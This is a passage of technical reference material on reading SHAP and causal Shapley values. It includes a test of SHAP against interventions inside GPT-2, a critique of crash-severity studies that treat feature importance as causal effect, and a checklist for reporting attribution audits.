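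Dillon and colleagues got a p-value of 0.85 for ad spend in the renewal data, which is no evidence of an effect. That is the right answer here, although a large p-value alone cannot show that there is no effect. Once usage and the last upgrade are known, ad spend varies only by a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99. With so little variation, a test could miss even a sizeable effect, so an auditor should report the confidence interval as well.

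Double machine learning fails when a confounder is missing from the table. For the discount, it estimated a large negative effect even after adjusting for the seven other columns, because none of them measures product need well enough. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. Dillon and colleagues say the remedy is randomisation, either in an experiment or in some natural form. A company might offer discounts at random, or compare customers just above and just below a revenue threshold that decides who gets one.

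The auditor also has to choose which columns to adjust for. Adjusting for interactions would remove the part of sales calls' effect that passes through interactions. Leaving out a confounder would create a spurious effect. Dillon and colleagues consider adjusting the safer choice when in doubt, but in the breakfast example, adjusting for glucose makes a harmless meal appear to prevent diabetes. In general, no statistic computed from the table can settle the choice, because it depends on which variables cause which.

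### Putting the causal graph into the Shapley value

Two variants of the Shapley value use causal knowledge about the features. One, introduced in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), uses only the orders of arrival in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, and each effect gets credit only for what it adds afterwards. The method gives up the symmetry property but keeps the other three. It fills in absent features conditionally on the present ones.

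One study applied asymmetric Shapley values to a neural network that predicts high income from census records. It used only orderings that put age, sex, native country and race before the eight other columns, such as marital status, education and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equal to about 3 percent of the model's accuracy. For an auditor looking for proxies, the asymmetric value shows how well sex alone predicts the network's output when the later columns are still unknown.

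Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value function instead:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The absent features are drawn from the values they would take if someone set the present ones. If speed limits affect impact speeds in the graph, setting the limit to 50 mph shifts the distribution of impact speeds. If the road's design determines both instead, setting the limit does not change impact speeds.

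The table shows the results of these methods for the 45 mph crash above. The network, f = 0.01 × impact speed, and the data are the same in every case. Each entry is the speed limit's attribution, and impact speed gets the rest of the 0.15.

| Assumed reason that limits and impact speeds go together | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit affects the speed | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
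| The road's design affects both | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Of the values compared here, only causal Shapley values are zero for the speed limit when it has no influence and nonzero when it does. Heskes and colleagues also split each value into direct and indirect parts. In the first row, the 0.05 is all indirect, because the network ignores the limit. But 0.05 is only half of the effect, since setting the limit to 50 mph raises the average prediction by 0.10. The causal Shapley value gives the other half to impact speed, because impact speed comes first in half of the orders. The asymmetric value gives the speed limit the full 0.10.

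A bicycle-rental example shows the difference on real data. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature in Washington, D.C. was about 13 °C, and an XGBoost model predicted about 6,100 rentals for the first day and 6,200 for the second. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to season, and causal values divided the attribution between season and temperature.

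Asymmetric values have their own weakness, since an irrelevant arrow can change them. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is on. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the auditor adds an arrow from the first feature to the second with a causal strength of zero, the first feature's value becomes 0 and the second's becomes 1/2.

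### How much the graph decides

Neither method needs a complete causal graph. According to Heskes and colleagues, a practitioner has to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and say whether the features in each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. The R and Python package in *shapr* (2025) takes this information as input. Causal knowledge can also reduce computing time, since asymmetric values need only 20 of the 128 coalitions in the paper's seven-feature example.

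The obvious objection is that the auditor's assumption determines the conclusion. In the table above, both rows use the same data and network, and the speed limit's causal value goes from 0.05 to 0 only because the assumption changed. A reader who doubts that speed limits slow drivers down will learn nothing about that question from a value calculated by assuming they do.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) infers the causal graph from the data, estimates each feature's total effect on the target, and multiplies the Shapley weights by the feature's share of these effects. A feature with no path to the target in that graph gets zero, however heavily the model uses it. The auditor could report the estimated effects directly if they are right, but any error in them affects every attribution. Inferring a graph from data also requires strong assumptions. Martin and Haufe succeeded on simulated systems, but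 those systems were linear with non-normal noise, as their algorithm requires.

The defence of these methods is that every causal claim needs assumptions, and a stated graph can be criticised. An auditor can also test how much the result depends on the graph. Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19*, computed causal Shapley values for boosted trees that predict COVID-19 case rates in US counties, and called their choice of causal order "quite subjective". In one order, the non-white share of the population influenced employment; in another, the reverse. When they shuffled the groups of features into 20 orders, the three most important features (non-white share, population density and commuting time) kept similar values, while the lesser ones varied a lot. This suggests that the order matters little for the top three features, but it does not test for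 hidden confounders, because all 20 orders used the same columns.

Even with a perfect causal graph, causal Shapley values would not measure effects on the outcome, because they explain the network's prediction. In the first towing example, setting "towed" to yes raises the network's output from 0.175 to 0.275, so towing gets a causal Shapley value of +0.10. Basu makes the same point about variables that the model uses but that do not influence the target. Raskutti and colleagues note that positive and negative contributions can cancel in causal Shapley values, as they can in marginal ones, so a value of zero can also mislead.

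Other variants explain the outcome instead of the prediction. Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values measure what observing one feature reveals about the outcome when the other features are set by intervention. This removes the false benefit of breakfast, but towing would still get +0.10, because the method only observes the feature of interest. An earlier variant, do-Shapley, sets every feature and would give towing zero. Martin and Haufe object that it gives zero to every feature when the outcome causes the features, as diabetes causes high glucose. But zero is correct for someone planning an intervention, because changing a glucose reading does not cure diabetes. An auditor could not use any of these values to learn what a particular network does.

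### SHAP values against measured effects

In most audits nobody can intervene on the system that produced the data. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, chose a system where they could, the inside of the small language model GPT-2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the language model's internal activity as 32,768 features, of which only a few are active at a time. The test had four steps:

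1. Run movie reviews through GPT-2 and record the features at the last word.
2. Train two classifiers to predict from these features whether a review is positive. One was a logistic regression with 76 percent accuracy, and the other was an MLP with 32 hidden units, which used 116 features and had 74 percent accuracy.
3. Compute SHAP values for the classifiers, with 100 background reviews.
4. Change one feature inside GPT-2, either by switching it off or by increasing it, and measure how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changes.

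The classifier stands in for the audited network, and GPT-2 stands in for the world. The SHAP values for the logistic regression were exact, so estimation error cannot explain any mismatch between them and the measured effects. The table gives rank correlations between the SHAP values and the measured effects, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Classifier | SHAP values compared | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
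|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | averaged over 2,000 reviews | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression | single reviews, active features only | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| MLP | averaged over 2,000 reviews | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| MLP | single reviews, active features only | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The averaged SHAP values had some power to predict which features matter but none to predict the direction of their effects. The result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because for a logistic regression, a feature's average signed SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average in the 2,000 reviews and its average in the 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same collection, so this difference, and therefore the sign of the average SHAP value, is mostly due to chance. The regression's weights, which don't depend on this difference, had a correlation of 0.41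 with the direction of the effects.

The single-review results avoid this flaw but are still weak. They also cover only one model, one layer and one task, and the researchers measured effects on the choice between two words, which is not quite the same as the sentiment the classifiers predict.

SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much more closely than they agreed with the measured effects, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 for the MLP. An auditor should therefore not treat agreement between explanation methods as evidence about causes.

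Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited reviews so that they knew what had changed. After they added a clause containing a sentiment word, SHAP had an AUC of 0.79 for identifying the features whose activity had changed. After they deleted a sentiment word, the AUC was 0.52, barely above chance. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another likely reason is that SHAP gives a value near zero to a feature that is off in the edited review and usually off in the background.

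### When an attribution does equal an effect

Raskutti and colleagues list three conditions under which the link between a feature and an outcome is causal. Randomisation means that the feature's value is unrelated to how each person would fare under any value. Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the one that setting the feature to its recorded value would have produced. Positivity means that every value of interest occurs. Under these conditions, the average outcome among records with a given value equals the average that would result from setting that value for everyone.

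The economy and sales calls columns in the renewal simulation both met these conditions, but only sales calls had SHAP values that understated its effect. This happened because the model also had a column for interactions, which sales calls influence. Whether an attribution can be read causally therefore also depends on the model's other inputs.

If the network predicts the average outcome correctly for every filled row, the other columns include every confounder, and none of them is a consequence of the feature, then

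$$v(\{j\}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_j, X_{-j})\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_j = x_j)\bigr]$$

In this case, the marginal value function for a single column gives the average outcome if someone set that column to x_j for everyone. Randomising the feature removes the need to record confounders, but the auditor still has to leave variables the feature affects out of the model's inputs. The records must also not be selected on anything the feature affects. This rules out many questions about crash records, which omit every trip without a crash.

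The SHAP value can differ from the effect even then, because it also averages over coalitions that include other columns. In the two-column crash example, the high speed limit added 0.10 to the risk on its own and 0.20 in the dark. If all the conditions held, its effect relative to the background would be 0.10 over all crashes and 0.20 over crashes in the dark. Its SHAP value was 0.15, which matches neither effect. The SHAP value equals the average effect when the feature does not interact with the other columns. If it does interact, the auditor should report v({j}) − v(∅) for the whole population, or compute the same difference within the group of interest.

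## Reading SHAP values from crash records

After a road crash, a police officer fills in a report with entries such as the speed limit, the lighting, the driver's age and the worst injury. Researchers train models on millions of these reports to predict how badly people get hurt, then rank the entries by importance and advise the authorities on what to change. Such advice requires knowing causal effects, which importance rankings don't measure.

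Crash studies often treat predictive importance as causal effect without examining whether that is justified. *A Systematic Review of Causal Machine Learning Approaches in Road Crash Analysis* (Ogbonnia, Ojerinde and colleagues, 2026) sorts 35 peer-reviewed articles from 2021 to 2025 into three levels: models that only predict, models with an explanation tool such as SHAP, and methods that estimate effects. Most of the articles belong to the first two levels. The review lists the continued confusion of predictive importance with causal effect among the field's critical gaps.

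### Five studies and their advice

*Exploring Factors Affecting Pedestrian Crash Severity Using TabNet* (Rafe and Singleton, 2023) uses SHAP to explain a TabNet trained on 8,812 Utah pedestrian crashes, which took 68 hours on a desktop computer. *Predicting and Explaining Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection* (Castellani, Papadovasilakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a search through hundreds of model configurations on Ohio records of 2.3 million vehicles. The final model was a logistic regression with 17 features.

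Two papers from Texas State University used neural networks. *Applying Tabular Deep Learning Models to Estimate Crash Injury Types* (Somvanshi, Tusti et al., 2025) studied motorcyclists aged 15 to 24, and *Tabular Data with Class Imbalance* (Somvanshi, Hebli et al., 2025) studied electric vehicles. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren et al., 2026) explained a TabPFN model of crashes involving automated vehicles.

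| Study | Records | Models | SHAP | Wording of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafe and Singleton | 8,812 pedestrian crashes | TabNet | yes | variables that "significantly influence crash outcomes" |
| Castellani and colleagues | 2.3 million vehicles | ridge logistic regression | yes | "the protective role of urban environments" |
| Somvanshi and colleagues, motorcyclists | 10,726 crashes | ARM-Net, MambaNet | no | "key factors influencing crash severity" |
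| Somvanshi and colleagues, electric vehicles | 23,301 crash records | TabPFN, MambaNet, MambaAttention | no | "top predictors" |
| Li and colleagues | 1,477 crashes | TabPFN | yes | some patterns "should be read as model associations" |

Only the Utah and automated-driving studies applied SHAP to a deep tabular model. Both Texas papers ranked the columns with XGBoost and a random forest, then trained the networks on the top ones. The rankings therefore describe the tree models, and nobody checked whether the networks relied on the same columns.

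The studies differ more in their wording than in their methods. Li and colleagues mostly write about what the fitted model associates with an injury class, and they warn that high mileage may reflect where a vehicle operates rather than a mechanism of injury. The Ohio and Utah studies describe SHAP values with the causal words "protective" and "influence". The motorcyclist study recommends stricter enforcement of helmet laws, which may be good advice, but its own table of helmet use supports it only weakly.

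### A damaged helmet looks worse than none

The motorcyclist study reports no SHAP values, but its helmet table lets us calculate them for a model that uses only the helmet column and fits the data perfectly. With one column, there are no orders to average over, so the SHAP value is the share of crashes in the rider's helmet category that were severe or fatal, minus that share across all crashes.

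| Helmet | Crashes | Severe or fatal | SHAP value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn, damaged | 3,437 | 35.6% | +9.0 |
| Not worn | 2,983 | 30.4% | +3.7 |
| Other | 536 | 23.3% | −3.3 |
| Worn, damage unknown | 1,228 | 23.2% | −3.4 |
| Worn, not damaged | 2,542 | 12.5% | −14.1 |
| All crashes | 10,726 | 26.6% | base value |

These values are exact, and refitting the model would not change them. If we read them as effects, a damaged helmet is more dangerous than no helmet. Somvanshi and colleagues come close to this reading when they write that many severe crashes involve riders with no helmet or a damaged one, as if the two were similar risks.

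Helmet damage is largely a result of the impact. Damaged helmets outnumber undamaged ones by nearly four to one in severe and fatal crashes, while undamaged helmets outnumber damaged ones by more than three to one in crashes without injury. The damage entry therefore indicates how hard the rider hit something, which the model can use to predict the injury.

This pattern can appear even if helmets protect riders in every crash. Suppose half the impacts are hard and half are soft. Without a helmet, the risk of severe injury is 0.50 in a hard impact and 0.10 in a soft one. A helmet lowers these risks to 0.35 and 0.08, and it is damaged in every hard impact but no soft one. Riders with damaged helmets then have a risk of 0.35, while riders without helmets have an average risk of 0.30 because their category includes both hard and soft impacts.

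Merging the three worn-helmet categories removes the information about damage. The merged category has a severe or fatal share of 25.4 percent, against 30.4 percent for riders without helmets, and the one-column model would give SHAP values of −1.3 and +3.7 respectively. The signs now agree with common sense, but the five-point gap is still only an association, because riders who wear helmets may also ride more slowly or drink less.

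### Other columns that describe the aftermath

The same problem is more extreme in the Utah data's column for the pedestrian's alcohol and drug test. Of the 69 pedestrians with a test result, 67 died, including all nine who tested negative. Of the 8,743 without a result, 4.7 percent died. The column mostly records whether someone ran a test, which in these records happened almost only after a death.

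Rafe and Singleton show one crash in detail, where the alcohol test result pushed the prediction towards a fatal outcome more than any other column did. They conclude that this underscores the importance of alcohol. A negative test would have been just as strong a sign of death in their data, so the attribution may be faithful to the network without being evidence about the effect of drinking.

They also numbered the categories in the order of their table, which makes the SHAP plots hard to read. Lighting is coded 1 for unlit darkness, 2 for lit darkness, 3 for daylight, 4 for dusk and 5 for dawn, so a "high" lighting value has no meaning. They report that crashes in urban areas are linked with a higher chance of death, but in their own table 4.9 percent of urban crashes were fatal, against 21.6 percent of rural ones. A simple table of deaths by road type is enough to reveal this contradiction,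 which could come from SHAP credit passing to correlated columns or from a misread colour scale, since urban is coded 0 and rural 1.

*RaX-Crash* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained tree models on New York City crash records and summarised their SHAP values for policy use. The inputs include the share of people ejected from the vehicle, the share with deployed airbags and even the distribution of injury outcomes, although the label comes from the counts of injured and killed people. Like helmet damage, airbag deployment is a sign of a hard impact, so a positive SHAP value for it would not show that airbags cause injuries. The better of the two tree models found fewer than 8 percent of the fatal crashes in the test data, which is another reason not to base policy on its explanation of deaths.

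Castellani and colleagues removed columns such as the number of deaths and the most harmful event before training. An auditor can apply the same rule to every column by asking whether the officer could have known its value before the impact.

### The crashes that did not happen

A police database contains only crashes, so a model trained on it estimates the risk of severe injury given that a crash occurred. The risk that matters for policy has two parts:

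$$P(\text{severe injury}) = P(\text{crash}) \times P(\text{severe injury} \mid \text{crash})$$

Anything that prevents crashes works on the first part, which the data don't contain. It can even look harmful in the second part.

Automatic emergency braking, one of the leading predictors in the electric vehicle study, can prevent severe crashes and still get a positive SHAP value for severity. Suppose 1,000 dangerous situations without the system lead to 1,000 crashes, 100 of them severe. In another 1,000 situations, the system prevents 500 crashes, mostly slow ones, and 80 severe crashes remain. The severe share of recorded crashes is then 10 percent without the system and 16 percent with it. A model with only this column has a base value of 12 percent and gives the system a SHAP value of +4 points in crashes where it was present, even though the system reduced the number of severe crashes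 by a fifth.

Selection can also create correlations between causes. If a crash needs at least one thing to go wrong, then sober drivers in crash records are more likely than drunk ones to have been on ice or going too fast. Conditioning on glucose has the same effect in the breakfast example. A network learns these correlations as readily as real ones.

Li and colleagues face this problem too. In 54 percent of their crashes, the automated vehicle was stopped or parked, and their SHAP values link those crashes to the no-injury outcome. These values don't show whether a more cautious vehicle has fewer crashes per mile, because the records leave out miles driven without a crash. The researchers say deployment decisions need data on exposure, meaning how much people or vehicles travel.

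### What the report leaves out or gets wrong

Impact speed may be the most important missing column. Officers arrive after the crash, so they can record the posted limit but rarely how fast anyone was going. Castellani and colleagues use the posted speed as an indicator of the car's speed. Other columns also partly stand in for speed. In Utah, 0.7 percent of pedestrians in right-turn crashes died, compared with 6.5 percent in all other crashes. Cars turn slowly, so a negative SHAP value for right turns would probably mostly reflect speed. Similarly, much of the "protective" effect of cities in the Ohio study may come from slow traffic, and some from the short distance to a hospital.

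Recorded columns contain errors as well. When Castellani and colleagues cleaned the Ohio data, they found several vehicles with the same identification number, cars with more than one "driver", and people in the driver's seat whom the report listed as passengers. They corrected what they could and deleted the rest. The deleted vehicles may have had different crashes from the ones that stayed, which could bias the remaining data.

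Some entries also depend on the officer's judgement, such as whether a driver was distracted. If officers investigate serious crashes more thoroughly, they will record more causes for those crashes, and the model will learn that a recorded cause predicts a serious injury. The Utah test results are an example. *Estimating Uncoded Crash Factors with Tabular Foundation and System One Models* (2026) uses pretrained tabular models to estimate factors that crash reports leave uncoded.

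Many minor crashes never reach the database. A rider whose helmet worked may ride home without reporting the crash, so the records make helmets look less effective than they are. Reporting rules also differ between sources. The automated-vehicle records come from manufacturers and operators, who report the most severe injury anyone alleged. Li and colleagues had to reduce 2,295 reports to 1,520 separate incidents.

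### Rebalancing moves the base value

Severe crashes are rare, so a network can score well without predicting any. Many studies therefore rebalance the classes before training. Both Texas papers used SMOTEENN, which creates synthetic rows between neighbouring real rows of a rare class, then deletes rows whose class differs from their neighbours'.

| Injury class, young motorcyclists | Before | After |
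|---|---|---|
| Severe or fatal | 2,858 (26.6%) | 3,304 (36.8%) |
| Moderate or minor | 6,246 (58.2%) | 1,039 (11.6%) |
| None | 1,622 (15.1%) | 4,636 (51.6%) |

The most common class became the rarest, and uninjured riders rose from 15 percent of the rows to more than half. A network fitted to the new rows, with the background drawn from those rows too, has a base value near 36.8 percent for a severe or fatal injury. The real share is 26.6 percent.

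The attributions move as well. If we give each class its new total but keep the mix of helmets within the class, the one-column helmet model changes as follows:

| Helmet | Predicted, original rows | SHAP value | Predicted, rebalanced rows | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn, damaged | 35.6% | +9.0 | 59.3% | +22.5 |
| Not worn | 30.4% | +3.7 | 42.4% | +5.6 |
| Worn, not damaged | 12.5% | −14.1 | 13.7% | −23.1 |

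Actual SMOTEENN rows would give somewhat different numbers, because SMOTEENN does more than reweight the classes. But the attribution of a damaged helmet more than doubles between the two halves of the table, although nothing about helmets has changed.

Rebalancing also inflated the reported accuracy. Somvanshi and colleagues report 87 percent accuracy for ARM-Net, which correctly classified 92 percent of the severe or fatal crashes, 37 percent of the moderate or minor ones and 94 percent of those without injury. These rates average to 87 percent only when weighted by the rebalanced class shares, so the test rows must have been rebalanced too. Weighted by the original shares, they average to about 60 percent, compared with 58 percent for a model that always predicts "moderate or minor".

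In the electric vehicle study, crashes without injury fell from the largest class to 18 percent of the rows, and severe or fatal crashes rose to 42 percent. SHAP values for a network trained on these rows would explain how its predictions differ from a baseline in which about two in five electric-car crashes kill or badly injure someone.

Li and colleagues added synthetic rows more cautiously. They raised each rare class to the geometric mean of its own size and the largest class's size. Applied to the whole dataset, this would increase minor injuries from 109 rows to 382. They also screened the synthetic rows with models trained only on real crashes. The share of minor injuries that the final model identified rose from 12 to 18 percent. The base value was still shifted, with an average predicted probability of 13.5 percent for minor injuries, which make up 7.4 percent of the crashes.

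The data included only 32 crashes with moderate or worse injuries, and the model misclassified all of those in the test set. Its predicted probability of such an injury was about 1 percent at speed limits up to 35 mph and 2.4 to 2.7 percent above that. The researchers say these curves are not evidence that the model can reliably identify severe injuries. The attribution for the speed limit explains that small difference in probability, so it deserves less weight than its first place in the ranking suggests.

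When rebalancing only reweights the classes, an auditor can undo it by multiplying each predicted class probability by the class's original share, dividing by its share after rebalancing, and rescaling the results to sum to one. In the helmet example, this turns the 59.3 percent back into 35.6 percent. The auditor then computes SHAP values on the corrected output, with real crashes as the background. With synthetic and deleted rows the correction is only approximate, so asking the developer for a network trained on the real rows is safer.

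### Why alcohol ranked low in Ohio

Castellani and colleagues found that alcohol and drugs had less influence in their model than the type of location, the posted speed or the circumstances of the crash. They take this as support for the Safe System Approach, a policy that emphasises road design and vehicle safety over individual fault. The ranking is weak evidence for the policy, though the policy may be sound.

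Their own plots show that a record of alcohol or drugs strongly raised the predicted severity in the few crashes that had one. Alcohol appears in 3.3 percent of the vehicle records and drugs in 1.3 percent. In a logistic regression, a yes/no column with weight w that is on in a share p of the records has a mean absolute SHAP value, on the log-odds scale, of

$$p \cdot |w|(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot |w|\,p = 2p(1-p)\,|w|$$

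For alcohol this is 0.064 times the weight, and for a column that is on half the time it is 0.5 times the weight, so the common column ties with alcohol if its weight is an eighth as large. This is the same problem as with the motorcycle and afternoon flags at the start of this reference, but with real prevalences. Castellani and colleagues mention low prevalence as a possible reason for the ranking, yet they treat the ranking as evidence about what matters in their conclusions.

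Three other things could keep alcohol's SHAP values low. The model also has columns for the driver's condition, seat belts and contributing circumstances. Drinking can affect all of these, so SHAP assigns them some of the credit for alcohol. The alcohol column describes the whole crash, so it is positive even for a sober driver hit by a drunk one. And if alcohol does much of its harm by causing crashes, a model of crash severity cannot measure that harm.

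In the same model, older occupants raise the predicted severity and older drivers lower it, which the researchers explain by the reckless driving of the young. But vehicles carried 1.35 people on average, so at least 65 percent of them held only one person. For a lone driver, the driver's age, the average age and the minimum age are the same number. A linear model can give these columns opposite signs, and only their sum describes how a lone driver's age changes the prediction. The minimum age had the largest SHAP values of the three, so the sum may well have the opposite sign to the driver's age attribution. Adding up the three attributions before interpreting them would show whether it does.

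### Estimating what a helmet does

Causal methods start from a specific change, such as putting a helmet on a rider who has none. When the confounders are in the table, a doubly robust estimator can adjust for them. Like double machine learning, it combines two models. One predicts the injury with and without a helmet, m₁(x) and m₀(x), and the other predicts the probability e(x) that this rider wears one. With T = 1 for a helmeted rider and Y = 1 for a severe injury, the estimated effect is

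$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[ m_1(x_i) - m_0(x_i) + \frac{T_i\,(Y_i - m_1(x_i))}{e(x_i)} - \frac{(1-T_i)(Y_i - m_0(x_i))}{1-e(x_i)} \right]$$

The last two terms use the actual injuries to correct the first model's errors. The estimate is right in large samples if either of the two models is right.

Suppose half of all crashes are fast and half slow. A helmet lowers the risk of injury from 0.50 to 0.40 in fast crashes and from 0.10 to 0.08 in slow ones, so its average effect is −6 points. Riders wear helmets in 40 percent of the fast crashes and 80 percent of the slow ones. The raw injury rates are then 18.7 percent for helmeted riders and 40 percent for the others, a difference of −21.3 points. If the injury model ignores speed and predicts these two averages, the correction terms add 5.3 and 10 points to that difference, which brings the estimate to −6 points.

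This works only because the model for e(x) includes speed as an input. Ogbonnia and colleagues found that a small part of the crash literature uses doubly robust methods, which they consider effective against confounding. With police records alone, though, these methods can't adjust for an impact speed that nobody recorded.

Hospital studies of helmets have used a simpler related method, propensity score matching, which pairs helmeted and unhelmeted patients who had a similar estimated chance of wearing a helmet. *The protective effect of helmet use in motorcycle and bicycle accidents* (Kuo, Kuo et al., 2017) applied it to 8,598 motorcyclists in a Taiwanese trauma registry. *Can helmet decrease mortality of craniocerebral trauma patients in a motorcycle accident?* (Choi, Cho et al., 2020) applied it to Korean emergency patients whose only diagnosis was a head injury. Both samples leave out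 the riders whom a helmet kept out of hospital or saved from a head injury, so matching within them misses part of the benefit.

### Two riders on one motorcycle

A better comparison is between two people on the same motorcycle when only one of them wears a helmet. Both were on the same road at the same speed, hit the same object and waited for the same ambulance, so the comparison controls for impact speed even if nobody measured it. The analyst still has to allow for differences between the two seats and between the two people.

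This design also works with records that include only fatal crashes. The risk ratio compares deaths among helmeted riders with deaths among bareheaded riders on the same motorcycles. A motorcycle whose riders both survived would add no deaths to either group, so leaving it out doesn't change the ratio.

Comparisons between motorcycle drivers and passengers in US fatal-crash records from 1976 to 1989 gave an estimated 35 percent lower risk of death with a helmet. The estimate rose from 14 percent in 1976 to 51 percent in 1989, and it was larger in crashes with minor or moderate damage to the motorcycle than in those with severe damage. *The effects of a mandatory motorcycle helmet law on helmet use* (2008) cites US highway safety agency estimates that helmets reduce the risk of death by 37 percent and of brain injury by 65 percent.

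In the merged Texas categories, the severe or fatal share was only about a sixth lower with a helmet. That difference covers all serious injuries, including broken legs, which a helmet does not prevent. It is also subject to every problem described above. A small SHAP value for helmets in such a model is therefore not evidence against the larger estimates.

### When the law changes

Comparing two riders gives the effect of a helmet in a crash, but a legislator needs the effect of a helmet law, which also depends on how many riders obey it and whether some stop riding. Changes in helmet laws provide evidence of that effect. Florida stopped requiring helmets for riders aged 21 and over who carried at least $10,000 of medical insurance. AAAM, an association of crash-injury specialists, reports in its *MCHelmet Policy White Paper* (2017) that riders under 21, whom the law still covered, were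 97 percent more likely to die in crashes after the change. Helmet use among those killed fell from 72 to 55 percent.

Helmets alone can't account for a 97 percent increase. If a helmet lowers the risk of death by 37 percent, those two shares imply that helmet use among young riders in crashes fell from about 80 to 66 percent, which would raise deaths per crash by about 8 percent. Most of the increase must come from something else, such as more young people riding or riding faster.

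Before-and-after studies therefore need a measure of exposure. *The effect of the 1992 California motorcycle helmet use law* (1994) used the number of registered motorcycles. Goldhagen, in *The Effect of the 1989 Motorcycle Helmet Law on Motorcycle Accident Deaths*, compared deaths and registrations in Texas over the six years before and after that state's law, and also compared the actual deaths with a prediction. Registrations are a rough measure because they don't measure how far people ride.

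Combining the two kinds of evidence gives a more cautious estimate. According to the Washington Traffic Safety Commission, annual surveys since 2008 have found helmet use 26 to 41 percentage points higher in states that require helmets for all riders. If a helmet reduces a rider's risk of dying in a crash by 37 percent, that difference would prevent between 10 and 15 percent of the deaths that would occur if nobody wore one. This calculation assumes that a helmet law changes only helmet use. If the law also persuades some people to give up motorcycles, it would prevent further deaths by reducing the number of crashes.

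## Reporting the audit and how reviewers use it

Anyone checking a SHAP audit has to recompute the values, which requires knowing every choice that went into them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices, though they note that it is not an agreed standard. Items R1 to R3 cover the question, R4 to R7 the method, and R8 to R10 the evidence.

### The checklist for one crash network

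The table shows what an audit report could state under each item for an MLP that predicts severe or fatal injuries from 22 columns of police crash records. The network and all its numbers are invented.

| Item | What to report | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training data, explained output | MLP with three hidden layers; 200,000 crashes from 2019 to 2023, no rebalancing; log-odds of a severe or fatal injury; 2,000 test records |
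| R2 | What counts as a feature, how the values appear | 22 columns, with each one-hot block as a single player; no towing, airbag or injury-count columns; signed values, no rescaling |
| R3 | Reference population | 1,000 random crashes from the training data; base value −2.94 |
| R4 | Value function | Marginal; all absent values come from the same background row |
| R5 | Sampling design | Permutation SHAP; 50 random orders, each forwards and backwards |
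| R6 | Properties that hold | Additivity, null player and linearity; symmetry only approximately, because the orders are a sample |
| R7 | Random variation | Ten reruns with new orders and background rows; list of seeds; largest standard deviation of any attribution 0.02 |
| R8 | Sanity check | Random weights in the last layer; correlation with the original signed values 0.04 |
| R9 | Fidelity and stability | Exact values for ten records: largest gap 0.03, no change of sign; 20 retrained networks, results in a separate table |
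| R10 | Known weaknesses | Speed limit and road type correlate, so some filled rows cannot occur; no impact speed; no trips without a crash |

R3 and R4 matter most for tabular data because together they define what an absent column means. R6 matters less because exact Shapley values always have the same four properties, so it is useful mainly for disclosing a shortcut that breaks one of them, such as using only the layer 1 coalitions.

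Sarpong and Commey's worked example for R9 is a tree model of credit risk with an "infidelity" of 0.012. This measure adds random noise to the record, multiplies each column's noise by its attribution, and compares the total with the actual change in the output. It treats the attribution as a slope, which a SHAP value is not, so the sample entry uses exact SHAP values instead. Computing them with 22 columns and 1,000 background rows takes about 4.2 billion network runs per record, or 70 minutes at a million runs per second.

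The checklist doesn't require the auditor to retrain the network. R7 covers the explainer's randomness, and the stability measures suggested for R9 concern small changes to the record. Sarpong and Commey list uncertainty from training among the open problems. Retraining can change the ranking of correlated columns, so the sample entry for R9 includes retraining anyway. The auditor should also hand over the weights and the background rows, plus the context table if the model is TabPFN.

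If a second auditor gets different numbers, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both audits explained the same output and treated the same columns as features. The next steps are to compare the value functions and background rows, and then to measure each audit's estimation error with a longer run. The methods themselves disagree only if a difference remains after all these checks.

### Showing the spread

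The imagined report would replace a single importance bar chart with a table like this one. The table gives mean absolute SHAP values on the log-odds scale, computed with the same test records and background rows for every network.

| Column | Deployed network | Average of 20 retrained networks | Range over the 20 | Networks that rank it first | Rank to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted speed limit | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.27–0.49 | 11 | 1–2 |
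| Road type | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.26–0.47 | 9 | 1–2 |
| Vehicle type | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.18–0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Lighting | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06–0.12 | 0 | 4 |

The speed limit ranks first in the deployed network, but the retrained networks are almost evenly split between those that rank it first and those that rank road type first, so the report ranks the two as tied. It can also list the two columns as a group.

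An interval needs a label that explains what it covers. If the speed limit's values have a standard deviation of 0.06 across the 20 networks, the 95 percent confidence interval for their average is about 0.35 to 0.41, but only about a third of the individual networks' values would fall inside it. A reader who wants to know what the next retraining might produce needs the range of values across the networks.

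### Adding direction with the φ-Table

A ranking of absolute values doesn't show whether a column raises or lowers the predictions. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, propose a table that adds a direction and an interval to each column's global importance:

1. Compute mean absolute SHAP values on a sample of records and keep the top k columns.
2. Standardise these columns and the model's predictions for the same records.
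3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the model's output, not the real outcome, from the chosen columns:

$$\tilde f(x_i) = \alpha + \sum_{j \in S_k} \beta_j\,\tilde x_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

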